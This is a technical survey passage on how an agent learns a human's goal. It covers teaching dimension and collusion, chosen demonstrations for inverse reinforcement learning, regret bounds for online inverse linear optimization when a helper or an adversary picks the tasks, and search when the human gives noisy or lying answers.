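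If the human wants exactly one of the 16 objects, the teaching dimension is 1, because showing the wanted object rules out every other goal. If "none of them" is also a possible goal, the human can still teach each of the original goals with one example. But to teach "none of them", they have to show all 16 objects and reject each one, because the agent can't otherwise rule out the objects it hasn't seen. Adding this goal therefore raises the teaching dimension from 1 to 16.

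The recursive teaching dimension avoids this by letting the agent take into account that the human is teaching. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) describe the calculation in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*. It finds the goals with the smallest teaching sets, removes them from the list, and repeats this with the remaining goals until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in the process.

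Here the recursive procedure first removes the 16 single objects, which take one example each to teach. That leaves only "none of them", which now needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1. If the lesson ends without the human showing a wanted object, the agent can infer that the human wants none of them, because a human who wanted one would have shown it.

The agent learns much more slowly from random examples than from either kind of teaching. If someone holds up the 16 objects at random, with repeats, the wanted object takes an average of 16 draws to appear. If the human wants none of them, the agent needs about 54 draws on average to see every object and be certain.

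The halving idea that limits the number of questions also limits the recursive teaching dimension. We can choose an example on which the goals disagree, keep the smaller group of goals, and repeat until only one goal is left. This takes at most log₂ N steps, and the examples used are a teaching set for that goal. We then remove the goal and start again with the rest. Any N goals therefore have a recursive teaching dimension of at most log₂ N, while the ordinary teaching dimension can be as high as N − 1, as it is for the 17 goals above.

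Teaching has an even larger advantage when the goal is a number. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) consider a threshold between 0 and 1, which could represent the lowest bath temperature a human wants. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, an agent needs about 1,000 random examples or 10 questions of its own choosing. A human who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above. Two are enough for any degree of accuracy, since the human can move them closer together. But Moran and colleagues point out that if the threshold could be any fraction, no finite set of examples would identify it exactly.

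Even a human who can't choose the examples may be able to help by choosing when to stop. Suppose the agent wants to know how often the human has tea instead of coffee, and the choice varies at random from morning to morning. To be 95% sure (δ = 0.05) of an estimate within ε = 0.05 of the true share, the agent needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) = 738 mornings by the standard formula. Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, analyse a human who knows the true share and ends the lesson once the observed share is close enough to it. If the agent knows the human is doing this, it can trust the observed share when the lesson ends. The average number of mornings then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many mornings instead of a hundred times as many. They proved this for normally distributed noise and found the same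 pattern in simulated coin flips.

### Helpful counterexamples

Kumar, Chen and Singla's *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* connects these measures to the method of proposals and counterexamples. If the agent has no preference among the goals that still fit, the number of counterexamples a helpful human needs equals the teaching dimension. If the agent always proposes the first such goal in a well-chosen fixed order, the number equals the recursive teaching dimension.

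With the 17 goals above, an agent without a preference among them might keep proposing single objects to a human who wants none. The human can only reject the object proposed each time, so the agent needs 16 counterexamples. An agent that proposes "none of them" first needs at most one. If that proposal is wrong, it is wrong only about the wanted object, so even an adversarial human has to show that object.

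A good order can help with much larger sets of goals. Suppose a mug can have up to ten features, and the human accepts it only if it has a handle, a lid and a blue glaze. The agent always proposes the longest list of required features that fits the evidence, so it begins with all ten. The human then shows it an acceptable mug that has only the handle, the lid and the glaze. This rules out the other seven features as requirements, so the longest list that still fits is the correct one.

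Without that preference, the agent might still think the lid is optional. The human would have to show and reject three more mugs, each missing one of the required features. If the human could only answer "no" to wrong proposals, the agent might go through 1,023 of the 1,024 possible lists.

The table gives Kumar and colleagues' results for this and two other sets of goals. The figures for a helpful human apply to an agent with a suitable fixed order. The other figures are lower bounds for any agent, ignoring constant factors.

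| What the human wants | Only "yes" or "no" | Adversarial choice | Random choice | Helpful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain features out of n | 2ⁿ | n | n | 1 |
| A range on each of d scales with n levels | (n(n + 1))ᵈ | d log(n + 1) | d | 2 |
| At most a certain level on one of d scales | d(n + 1) | d + log(n + 1) | log d | 1 |

When the goal is a range on each scale, the human can show two opposite corners of the acceptable region, and the agent proposes the smallest region that contains both.

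The first row also shows that adversarially chosen examples don't always slow learning much. An agent that starts by requiring all n features can only be wrong by requiring too many. Every counterexample is then an acceptable mug that lacks at least one feature on the agent's list, so the agent can remove that feature. This can happen at most n times, whoever chooses the mugs.

### Codes and collusion

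If the human and the agent can agree on a code in advance, they can make the number of examples as small as they like. Suppose they number the goals and agree that holding up object 7 means goal 7, whether or not the human wants object 7. One example is then enough to identify any goal on a list of up to 16, however complicated the goal. But the number of examples no longer measures how hard the goals are to teach, and an agent without the code would learn only one fact about object 7. Researchers call this collusion. In a cooperative game, such a code is another joint strategy that works only if both players know it.

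Definitions of teaching therefore restrict how an agent may interpret examples. The original teaching dimension has the strictest rule, requiring the examples themselves to rule out every other goal. Kumar and colleagues use a looser rule for agents whose preferences change as they learn. Once the agent favours one goal, further examples that fit that goal must not make it switch to another. This rules out a code in which each new object signals a new goal. Zhu and colleagues write that there is no generally accepted definition of collusion, but that the recursive teaching dimension meets the strictest standard in the literature for avoiding it.

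Even so, the recursive version depends on a shared understanding. If the human is interrupted before showing the object they want, the agent will wrongly conclude that they want nothing. The human and the agent also need the same order of preference, and it isn't obvious how they would come to share one.

In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) offer some evidence that such an understanding can develop through practice. They trained two programs on a game in which one describes an object and the other identifies it. Suppose the choices are a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone, and the only permitted words are colours and shapes. No single word, taken literally, identifies the blue sphere. But if the first program sends "blue", the second can infer that the word refers to the sphere, because "cone" would have been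 clearer for the cone.

The two programs trained in turns, with one held fixed while the other adapted to it. When people had set the meanings of the messages beforehand, the programs used a number of messages close to the recursive teaching dimension. However, the programs had practised together, unlike a human and a new agent.

### Teaching a goal through demonstrations

When the human teaches by demonstration, each example is an action or a path, and it rules out the rewards that would have made some other action better. In the earlier example of three places in a row, the inequality from the doorway follows from the other two. The human can therefore teach everything with two single steps, one at each shelf, or with one walk that includes both steps.

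Cakmak and Lopes (2012) proposed a way to choose demonstrations automatically, which Brown and Niekum (2019) describe and test in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method draws many rewards at random, picks the demonstration that rules out the most of them, and repeats until few remain. The share that remains estimates the volume of the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations.

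Volume is a misleading measure of how many rewards remain compatible with the demonstrations. Suppose the human demonstrates two equally good routes from the same place. The agent learns that the two routes have the same value, which confines the compatible rewards to a slice with no volume. The method then stops, even though infinitely many rewards remain in that slice.

Brown and Niekum count inequalities instead. Their method lists the inequalities that the human's full behaviour implies and removes any that follow from the others. It then picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities, then the one that covers the most of those still uncovered, and so on until all are covered. Any reward that satisfies them all, apart from one that is the same everywhere, leads the agent to act as well as the human in that task. This still doesn't identify the goal, which might require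 different behaviour in another task.

They compared the two methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features. A demonstration was a single step.

| Method | Steps shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 random rewards | 5.2 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 1 million random rewards | 6.7 | 20% | 27 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million random rewards | 8.5 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
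| Covering inequalities | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method used fewer demonstrations because it stopped too early. With about 17 well-chosen steps, the agent acted correctly on nearly all 81 squares. In a separate test on 100-square grids, where each demonstration was a whole path, the agent also had less loss with chosen demonstrations than with random ones after the first few.

In these tests the agent treated the demonstrations as ordinary behaviour. Brown and Niekum also built an agent that expects the human to teach. It multiplies the usual Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations by

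exp(−λ × gap)

where the gap compares how informative the demonstrations are with how informative the best set of the same size would be, if θ were the goal. The number λ expresses how confident the agent is that the human is teaching. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary Bayesian IRL agent.

In one example, the human demonstrates a single path along a row of places in three colours. The ordinary agent assigns equal likelihood to every goal that makes the path optimal. The agent that expects the human to teach favours the goal of liking orange and black equally, and both more than white, because a human who liked black best would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right. In a task of sorting balls into bins, with 50 randomly drawn goals, this agent needed fewer informative demonstrations to learn than the ordinary one.

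### Adapting the lesson to the agent

Brown and Niekum's human plans all the demonstrations in advance. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) instead let the human choose each demonstration after seeing how the agent currently behaves. The agent uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL that adjusts the feature weights after each demonstration.

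The first case is a human who knows the agent's current weights and exactly how the agent will update them. This human looks for the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to a target that produces good behaviour. If there is always a demonstration that moves the weights almost directly towards the target, each one the human chooses removes at least a fixed share of the remaining distance. If that share is 20%, 11 demonstrations leave less than a tenth of the original distance and 21 leave less than a hundredth.

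The number of demonstrations needed to get within ε of the human's total reward therefore grows only as log(1/ε). Abbeel and Ng's bound for demonstrations that weren't chosen to be informative grows as 1/ε², though it makes fewer assumptions about the human. Kamalaruban and colleagues add that if a helpful human can steer an agent this quickly, an attacker may also be able to steer it easily.

A real human won't know the agent's weights, so they also tested one who sees only its behaviour. After every five demonstrations, this human gives the agent some driving tests, then demonstrates the task with the largest difference in reward between the agent's driving and their own.

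The experiments used a car simulator with 40 lanes of eight types. The agent already knew how to avoid cars and stones, and had to learn about grass, pedestrians and a carpool lane. Its weights approached the target fastest when the human had full knowledge of the agent, but they still approached it much faster with a human who relied on tests than with one who picked demonstrations at random. On the carpool lane, the tests led to better driving than full knowledge did, because they drew the human's attention to the task where the agent was losing the most reward.

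Choosing demonstrations this way backfired when the agent could not represent the goal. In another version, the human liked using the reserved lane unless police were present. The agent could only add up a separate value for each feature, so it could not express that exception. Neither random nor chosen demonstrations taught it how to drive in that lane. The human who relied on tests kept returning to the lane because the agent kept failing there, and the agent drove worse overall than one given random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the agent could also use squared terms in its reward.

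### What the human has to know

The very small counts in this literature usually depend on the human knowing how the agent learns. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a slight misunderstanding spoils the lesson. Many learning methods pull their estimates towards zero so as not to overreact to a few observations. Suppose the human values each spoonful of sugar at θ, and the agent hears a rating y for x spoonfuls. One such method then estimates

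θ = xy / (x² + λ)

where λ sets how strongly the agent pulls the estimate towards zero.

If the true value of θ is 1 and λ is 1, an honest rating of 1 for one spoonful leads to an estimate of 0.5. A human who knows this can give a rating of 2 instead, and the agent will estimate exactly 1. But if λ is actually 2, the same exaggerated rating leads to an estimate of 0.67, and if λ is 0, the agent takes the rating at face value and estimates 2. The agent can correct the error if it has the value of λ that the human assumed.

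A teaching set in Goldman and Kearns's sense is safer, because it works for every agent that has the true goal on its list and discards the goals that don't fit the examples, however it ranks them. It needs more examples, though, such as the 16 it takes to teach "none of them".

Finding the best examples can also take too much computation. Each example rules out some of the wrong goals, and the human wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This is the set-cover problem, and no known fast algorithm always finds its smallest solution. Brown and Niekum's method is fast because it only picks the best next demonstration at each step, so it may use more demonstrations than necessary. Manurangsi proves that even calculating the recursive teaching dimension takes more than polynomial time, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true.

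People don't work through such calculations before they demonstrate something. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent show them what a good lesson looks like, which it can do without knowing their goal. For example, it could explain that to teach a threshold of 0.3, a person can show one case at 0.29 that falls short and one at 0.31 that passes. The human can then apply the same pattern to the threshold they have in mind.

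## Who chooses the tasks: the agent, or an adversary

Even if the human makes no effort to teach, an agent can learn quickly by choosing which tasks the human performs. If someone else chooses the tasks, the agent has to learn from the ones it is given, and an adversary can choose tasks that slow its learning. Amin and colleagues compare the two cases. In both, the human is honest and acts optimally, so the only difference is who chooses the tasks.

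In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the human maximises θ + R in each task. The agent knows R, the reward for the task at hand, such as parking a car. It doesn't know θ, which is the same in every task and includes concerns such as courtesy to other drivers. An agent that maximised R alone might park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars.

### Tasks that the agent designs

Suppose a house has ten rooms and a hallway. From any room, the human can stay or step out into the hallway, where they then remain. Each component of θ is how much the human likes one of the rooms, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the hallway counts as 0. For each task, the agent sets a payment, possibly negative, for being in each room. The human stays in a room if their liking for it plus the payment is above 0, and otherwise leaves.

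If the human's liking for the kitchen is 0.3, the agent can find it by halving the range of possible values.

| Task | Payment in the kitchen | What the human does | Remaining range for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

The middle of the last range is 0.3125, which is off by at most 0.0625. In general, reaching an accuracy of ε takes log₂(1/ε) tasks, rounded up, so it takes 4 tasks for ε = 0.1 and 10 for ε = 0.001.

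The agent can search all ten rooms at once, because it sets each payment separately and each demonstration shows what the human would do in every room. So the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, and 4 would also be enough for a house with a thousand rooms. The human's effort does grow, because each demonstration would then contain a thousand choices. If the human could show only one choice at a time, the ten-room house would take 40 demonstrations.

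With this method, the agent can identify the goal, which it could never do by watching a single task. It still can't tell whether the human assigns the same extra reward to every place, including the hallway. This doesn't matter, because Amin and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state.

### Tasks that an adversary chooses

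Few agents can change a person's environment and hand out payments, so Amin and colleagues also let an adversary choose each task, including R. The agent proposes what to do, and the human accepts if the proposal's value is within ε of the best possible. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the human demonstrates the best behaviour. The human only has to notice that a loss is too large, not say how large it is.

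A list x of d numbers describes each option, such as the share of time spent in each of d rooms. The absolute values of these numbers add up to at most 1. The option is worth (θ + R) · x, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. At first, the agent knows only that each entry of θ is between −1 and 1.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains θ. It works as follows.

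1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every possible θ, which is a ball of radius √d.
2. In each task, act as if the ellipsoid's centre c were the goal.
3. After a mistake, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre, keep the half that contains θ, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around that half.

The human's demonstration tells the agent which half to keep. Let δ be the human's option minus the agent's, entry by entry. The human's option was better by more than ε, so (θ + R) · δ > ε. The agent had chosen the best option for c, so (c + R) · δ ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes R and leaves

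(θ − c) · δ > ε

The true goal therefore lies on the side of the cut where this product is positive.

To bound the number of mistakes, Amin and colleagues compare how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can get. A standard result says that each cut multiplies its volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which for d = 10 removes at least 4.4%. But the ellipsoid can't shrink to nothing, because the cuts never come too close to θ. If a cut discards some goal θ′, then (θ′ − c) · δ < 0, and so (θ − θ′) · δ > ε. The absolute values of δ's entries add up to at most 2, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one component. Every goal closer than that survives, which leaves at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. The volume can therefore fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d, and the number of mistakes M satisfies

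M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the agent is guaranteed to make at most about 1,065 mistakes when an adversary chooses the tasks, compared with 4 demonstrations when the agent designs them. The agent may make far fewer mistakes than this bound allows.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes, whatever method the agent uses. Each of the adversary's tasks offers two options, one worth 0 and the other worth θ_j + R_j for a single component j. The adversary draws each component of θ at random and asks about each in turn. It then adjusts R so that the midpoint of each component's remaining range is worth exactly 0, and asks about all the components again. The agent can do little better than guess, so it is wrong about half the time until the ranges are so narrow that a wrong answer loses less than ε in value. The agent asks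 much the same halving questions when it designs the tasks, but the adversary asks them one at a time and makes the agent guess first. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof guarantee at least 5 mistakes on average.

Most of the gap between 5 and 1,065 comes from using an ellipsoid. The agent could instead keep the exact region of possible goals and act on its centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. The same argument then gives a bound of about 2.2 d ln(4/ε) mistakes, which is 80 in this example and grows at the same rate as the lower bound. This method takes more computation, because the region's description gets longer with every mistake.

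These bounds don't guarantee that the agent will ever identify θ, because the adversary can keep setting the same task. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the ellipsoid's centre is within ε of θ in every component, but the agent can't ensure that it reaches this point when someone else chooses the tasks.

The agent has a better chance of learning the human's goal if the environment is fixed and it can choose R. If it sets R to −c, where c is its current estimate, every option looks equally good to it. When the estimate is far enough off, at least one option is actually much worse than another, and the human will correct the agent for trying it. Some sequence of such tasks, with suitable choices among the tied options, makes the estimate accurate after about d² log(d/ε) tasks. This works only if the options vary in every respect that matters.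 For example, if every route to work passes the same bakery, the agent can't learn from the choice of route what the human thinks of the bakery.

So far, each demonstration has described the human's complete behaviour. If the human shows only a single path, they should start it where the agent went wrong, because a path from the beginning might never reach that situation. A single path also depends partly on chance, so the agent collects a batch of corrections and uses their average to make each cut. The bound on mistakes then rises to the order of (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)), up to smaller logarithmic factors, and holds with probability 1 − δ.

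### Adding up losses instead of counting mistakes

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem that a map service faces. For each trip, the service recommends one of several routes, which differ in features such as travel time, traffic and number of turns. It then sees which route the person takes, but never learns how much worse its suggestion was. The paper calls this contextual recommendation. Other researchers call it online inverse linear optimization, because the agent infers a linear goal from a series of optimal choices.

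In round t, the agent recommends an option x̂_t from a menu that an adversary may have chosen, and the human then picks the option x_t with the highest θ · x. The regret after T rounds is

θ · (x₁ − x̂₁) + … + θ · (x_T − x̂_T)

On the usual scale, which differs from that of Amin and colleagues, θ and all the options are vectors of length at most 1, so no single loss exceeds 2.

Regret counts every loss, however small. With ε = 0.1, an agent could lose 0.09 in each of 10,000 rounds without making a mistake in Amin and colleagues' sense, but its regret would be 900. An agent with a total regret of at most 40 can lose 0.1 or more in at most 400 rounds, but it may never stop making small errors, since losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1.

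The human always shows the best option, so this is coactive learning with α = 1, and its simple update keeps regret below 2√T. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider proved in 2017 that regret grows no faster than √T in the online version of inverse optimization. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) explain why better rates are possible in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. An agent facing arbitrary linear losses can't improve on √T, but here the human's choice is more informative because it is optimal for the same goal that determines the losses.

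The agent again learns from each choice which side of a cut through its estimate contains θ. But it no longer knows whether its loss exceeded ε, so the cut may pass very close to θ and remove nearly all the volume around it. Gollapudi and colleagues solve this by adding a margin of 1/T around the region of possible goals and using the centre of gravity of the enlarged region as the estimate. Any round with a loss of at least 1/T reduces the enlarged volume by a constant factor. The enlarged region always contains a ball of radius 1/T around θ, so its volume can fall by a factor of at most about T^d, and there can be only about d log T such rounds. The other rounds together add at most 1 to the regret, which is therefore of the order of d log T.

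This method becomes very slow because the region gains a new boundary almost every round. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that each round takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ steps, which is 10¹⁴ for d = 10 and T = 1,000. Their own method achieves the same d log T regret, but its computing time per round doesn't depend on T. It uses the online Newton step, which moves the estimate further in directions where it has received fewer corrections.

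Their proof uses the human's optimality in a simple way. Let g_t = (θ − c_t) · (x_t − x̂_t), where c_t is the agent's estimate. The sum of these gaps, G, is at least as large as the regret. For a suitable constant C and step size η, the standard guarantee for the online Newton step is

G ≤ C d ln T / η + η × (sum of g_t²)

If the human always chooses the best option, every gap g_t is between 0 and some maximum B, so g_t² is at most B g_t. With η = 1/(5B), the last term is at most G/5. Moving it to the left-hand side shows that G is at most of order d ln T.

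Sakaue and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which on this scale is √d. Suppose every component of θ is either 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random. In each of the first d rounds, the agent has to choose between more and less of one feature that it hasn't seen before. It chooses wrong half the time and loses 2/√d for each mistake, so its average total loss is √d.

### A bound that does not grow with time

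A bound of d log T makes the average loss approach zero but allows the total loss to grow without limit. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident learning from an experienced doctor's choices. Under a d log T bound, the resident's mistakes could keep harming patients throughout a long career. A bound that doesn't depend on T limits the total harm.

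Gollapudi and colleagues had found a bound that doesn't depend on T, but it grows as exp(O(d log d)). Even if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be 10 billion for d = 10. They asked whether a bound could be both independent of T and polynomial in d. In February 2026, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* resolved the question only for menus with a special structure, called M-convex sets. Between August and October, four papers resolved it for all menus.

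*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gave the first answer by extending Joshi and colleagues' weighted vote from a finite list of goals to the infinitely many values that θ can take. Dewasurendra combines grids of every fineness in a single vote, because θ would usually fall between the points of any one finite grid, which could add a little regret in every round. For d = 10, the proof implies that at most 80 rounds have regret above 1/16, and at most 190 have regret above 1/16,000. The total regret is at most about 98, however long the agent continues.

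This method is far too slow to use in general because the number of candidates can grow as T to a power proportional to d. It also doesn't estimate the goal, since the option that wins the vote may not be the best one for any single θ.

Cai and colleagues found a fast method that estimates the goal, with regret at most about 21d. Like the online Newton step, it takes shorter steps in directions where it has had many corrections. Each step brings the estimate closer to the true goal θ by an amount that depends on the loss in that round, but adds an error proportional to the square of s_t, which measures how unfamiliar the direction is. The initial distance from θ and the sum of these squares therefore limit the total regret. With one unknown weight, the earlier kind of update makes s_t² shrink like 1/t, so the sum grows like ln T. The new update shortens the steps faster, so s_t² shrinks like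 1/t² and the sum stays finite.

Soon afterwards, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proved a regret bound that grows as √d, the best possible rate. But its method has no proven polynomial limit on running time, and the full regret bound is 2²¹√d, or about 6.6 million for d = 10.

Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, achieved the same rate with a practical constant and polynomial running time. Their agent becomes cautious even faster than Cai and colleagues' does, but only temporarily. If the extra caution were permanent, the estimate could stop moving too early. In one example with d = 10, an estimate that should reach 1 would never get past 0.95, even though every correction pushed it in the right direction. Their method removes each increase in caution once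 the estimate has moved far enough in that direction. This keeps the regret below 13√d for every T.

AI systems found both fast methods. Cai and colleagues' system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved their main result from a single prompt. A system built on Gemini 4 found Gupta and colleagues' proof, and they checked the results with the proof checker Lean.

| Method | Growth of regret | Limit for d = 10 | Computation per round |
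|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and co-authors | √T | None | Low |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | None | Grows steeply with T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | None | Does not grow with T |
| Dewasurendra | d | 98 | Grows as a power of T that depends on d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | 208 | Does not grow with T |
| Sakaue | √d | 6.6 million | No polynomial bound known |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d | 40 | Grows slowly with T |
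| Lower bound for any method | √d | 3.2 | |

In the fastest version of Gupta and colleagues' method, the average computation per round grows as d² log T. They leave open whether an agent can achieve √d regret with computation per round that doesn't depend on T.

### Choices that fall short of the best

The regret bounds of Cai and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues hold as long as the human's choice in every round is at least as good, by the human's own standard, as the agent's recommendation. The choice doesn't have to be the best option. Regret then measures how far the agent's recommendations fall short of the human's actual choices.

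Matching the best available option is much harder with such a human. Gollapudi and colleagues study a version of the problem in which the agent offers two suggestions and the human may choose any option at least as good as both. With enough options available, the agent's regret relative to the best one can grow exponentially with d.

Sakaue and colleagues allow the human's choices to fall short in any round, even below the agent's recommendation. They write Δ for the human's total shortfall from the best options. Compared with what the human did, the agent's regret is then at most of the order of

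d ln T + √(Δ d ln T)

The agent doesn't need to know Δ. It runs the online Newton step with several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have worked best.

The square root matters when small errors persist. Suppose d = 10 and the human loses 0.01 in each of a million rounds, so Δ is 10,000. Ignoring constants, a bound proportional to Δ would be about 10,000, whereas this one is about 1,300. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) improves the bound to the order of √d + d^(1/4)√Δ, which is about 180 in the same example and depends on T only through Δ.

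## Humans who err, are still learning, or sometimes mislead

A single wrong answer can prevent an agent that learns by elimination from ever finding the human's goal. If the human in the storeroom wants object 3 but mistakenly says that it isn't among the first eight, the agent permanently rules out object 3. An agent that allows for mistakes has to ask more than four questions, and the number depends on whether the mistakes occur at random or at the worst possible moment.

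### Random errors

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer to each yes-or-no question with probability p, independently of the other answers. To find one object out of N, the agent then needs about

log₂ N / (1 − H(p)) questions, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is about whether an answer is wrong. A reliable answer to a halving question provides one bit of information, and noise reduces this by H(p) bits.

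| Probability of a wrong answer | Bits per answer | Questions for 16 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 14.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No finite number |

The formula follows from how each answer changes the probability the agent assigns to the wanted object. When p is 0.1 and the agent's question splits the probability evenly, a right answer multiplies the wanted object's probability by 1.8 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2. In doublings, that is a gain of 0.85 nine times out of ten and a loss of 2.32 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.53 per question. Raising the probability from 1/16 to nearly 1 takes four doublings, so the agent needs about 4/0.53, or 7.5, questions. When p is 0.5, every answer multiplies the probability by 1, so the agent learns nothing.

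*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares the problem to sending a message over a noisy line. The object's position is the message, and each question uses the line once. For long lists, the formula gives the average number of questions necessary and sufficient to make the chance of a wrong result approach zero.

For a list of only 16 objects, the formula is too optimistic. With p = 0.1, even the best seven questions identify the right object only 85% of the time. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give a guarantee that includes the cost of confidence. Suppose the objects stand in a row, and each time the agent names one, the human replies that it is the right one or that the right one is further left or further right. The agent keeps a weight for each object, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and stops when one object has a large enough share. To be right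 with probability 1 − δ, it needs on average at most

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / (1 − H(p))

questions. For 16 objects and 95% confidence, that is 17.6 questions when p is 0.1 and 321 when p is 0.4. A good prior helps a little. If the human wants object 1 half the time and is otherwise equally likely to want any of the rest, the entropy of the prior, 2.95, replaces log₂ 16 = 4, and the bound for p = 0.1 falls to 15.6.

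The agent cannot avoid asking some extra questions to become more confident. If it can ask only whether the object comes before a certain point in the row, a lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) implies that halving the permitted chance of error takes about 0.8 more questions when p is 0.1 and 17 more when p is 0.4, at least for long rows.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the human's errors are independent of each other. But someone who has misread a label will give the same wrong answer each time the agent asks.

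### One deliberate lie

Now suppose the human may lie once, at any point, and the agent knows this. The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam each proposed this as a game. With 16 objects, the agent needs exactly seven questions.

Six questions are too few to identify one of 16 objects with certainty when one answer may be a lie. If the agent asks q questions, each object can produce q + 1 patterns of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. The agent can be certain of the object only if no two objects share a pattern, so 16(q + 1) can't exceed 2^q, the number of possible patterns. Six questions would need 112 patterns, but there are only 64. Seven would need 128, which is exactly the number available.

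Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, describe a strategy that uses all seven questions. The agent numbers the objects from 0 to 15 in binary and asks for the four digits one by one. Suppose the answers are 0101. The object is 5 if the human told the truth, and 4, 7, 1 or 13 if the human lied about one digit. The agent has three questions left.

1. It asks whether the object is 5 or 4. If the answer is "no", either the human wants 5 and has just lied, or they lied earlier and want 7, 1 or 13. The lie is used up in every case, so two ordinary halving questions settle which of the four it is.
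2. If the answer is "yes", objects 7, 1 and 13 would each require two lies, so only 5 and 4 remain. The agent asks whether it is 5. A "yes" settles it, because 4 would now require two lies.
3. If the answer is "no", the human has lied once whichever object they want, so the agent can trust the answer when it asks again.

Asking each of the four questions twice, and a third time if the answers differ, would take up to nine questions. The gap widens for longer lists. Osthus and Watkinson's strategy finds one number among a million with 25 questions, the fewest possible, while repetition can take 41.

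The seven-question strategy finds the object whenever at most one answer is wrong, which happens in 85% of attempts when errors are random with p = 0.1. A human who lies exactly once gives more wrong answers than one who errs at random does on average, but the agent always finds the object because there is never more than one wrong answer.

The same count works for larger budgets. With two lies the agent needs at least 10 questions for 16 objects, and with three it needs at least 13. If the agent may ask only whether a number is below some value, *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) cites a bound of

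log₂ N + C log₂ log₂ N + a term of order C log C

for a corruption budget of C lies. For a million objects, log₂ log₂ N is only 4.3, so a few lies add little to a long search.

### Wrong choices from changing menus

A corruption budget is harder to handle when the human chooses from menus that change every round, because an error about one menu can mislead the agent about many others. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue solve this problem for M-convex menus, which allow items to be swapped one at a time.

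For example, a shop might let the human fill a hamper with any three of five items, A to E. Swapping B for D between the hampers ABC and ADE gives ADC and ABE, which the shop also allows. A menu is M-convex if, for any two options and any item that one has more of, you can swap one unit of it for one unit of an item that the other has more of, and both resulting options are still on the menu. A shop that sells only the hampers AB and CD fails this test, because swapping A for either C or D gives hampers it doesn't sell.

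On an M-convex menu, an option is optimal exactly when no single swap would improve it. So when a human fills the hamper with A, B and C, the agent learns six comparisons from one choice: each of these items is worth more than either D or E. When the human picks the fixed hamper AB, the agent learns only that A and B together are worth at least as much as C and D together.

The agent keeps a list of the comparisons it has learned and acts on any ranking of the items consistent with them. It can choose wrongly only when its ranking has some pair in the wrong order, and the human's choice then adds a new comparison to the list. With d items there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the agent makes at most d(d − 1)/2 mistakes, or 45 for d = 10.

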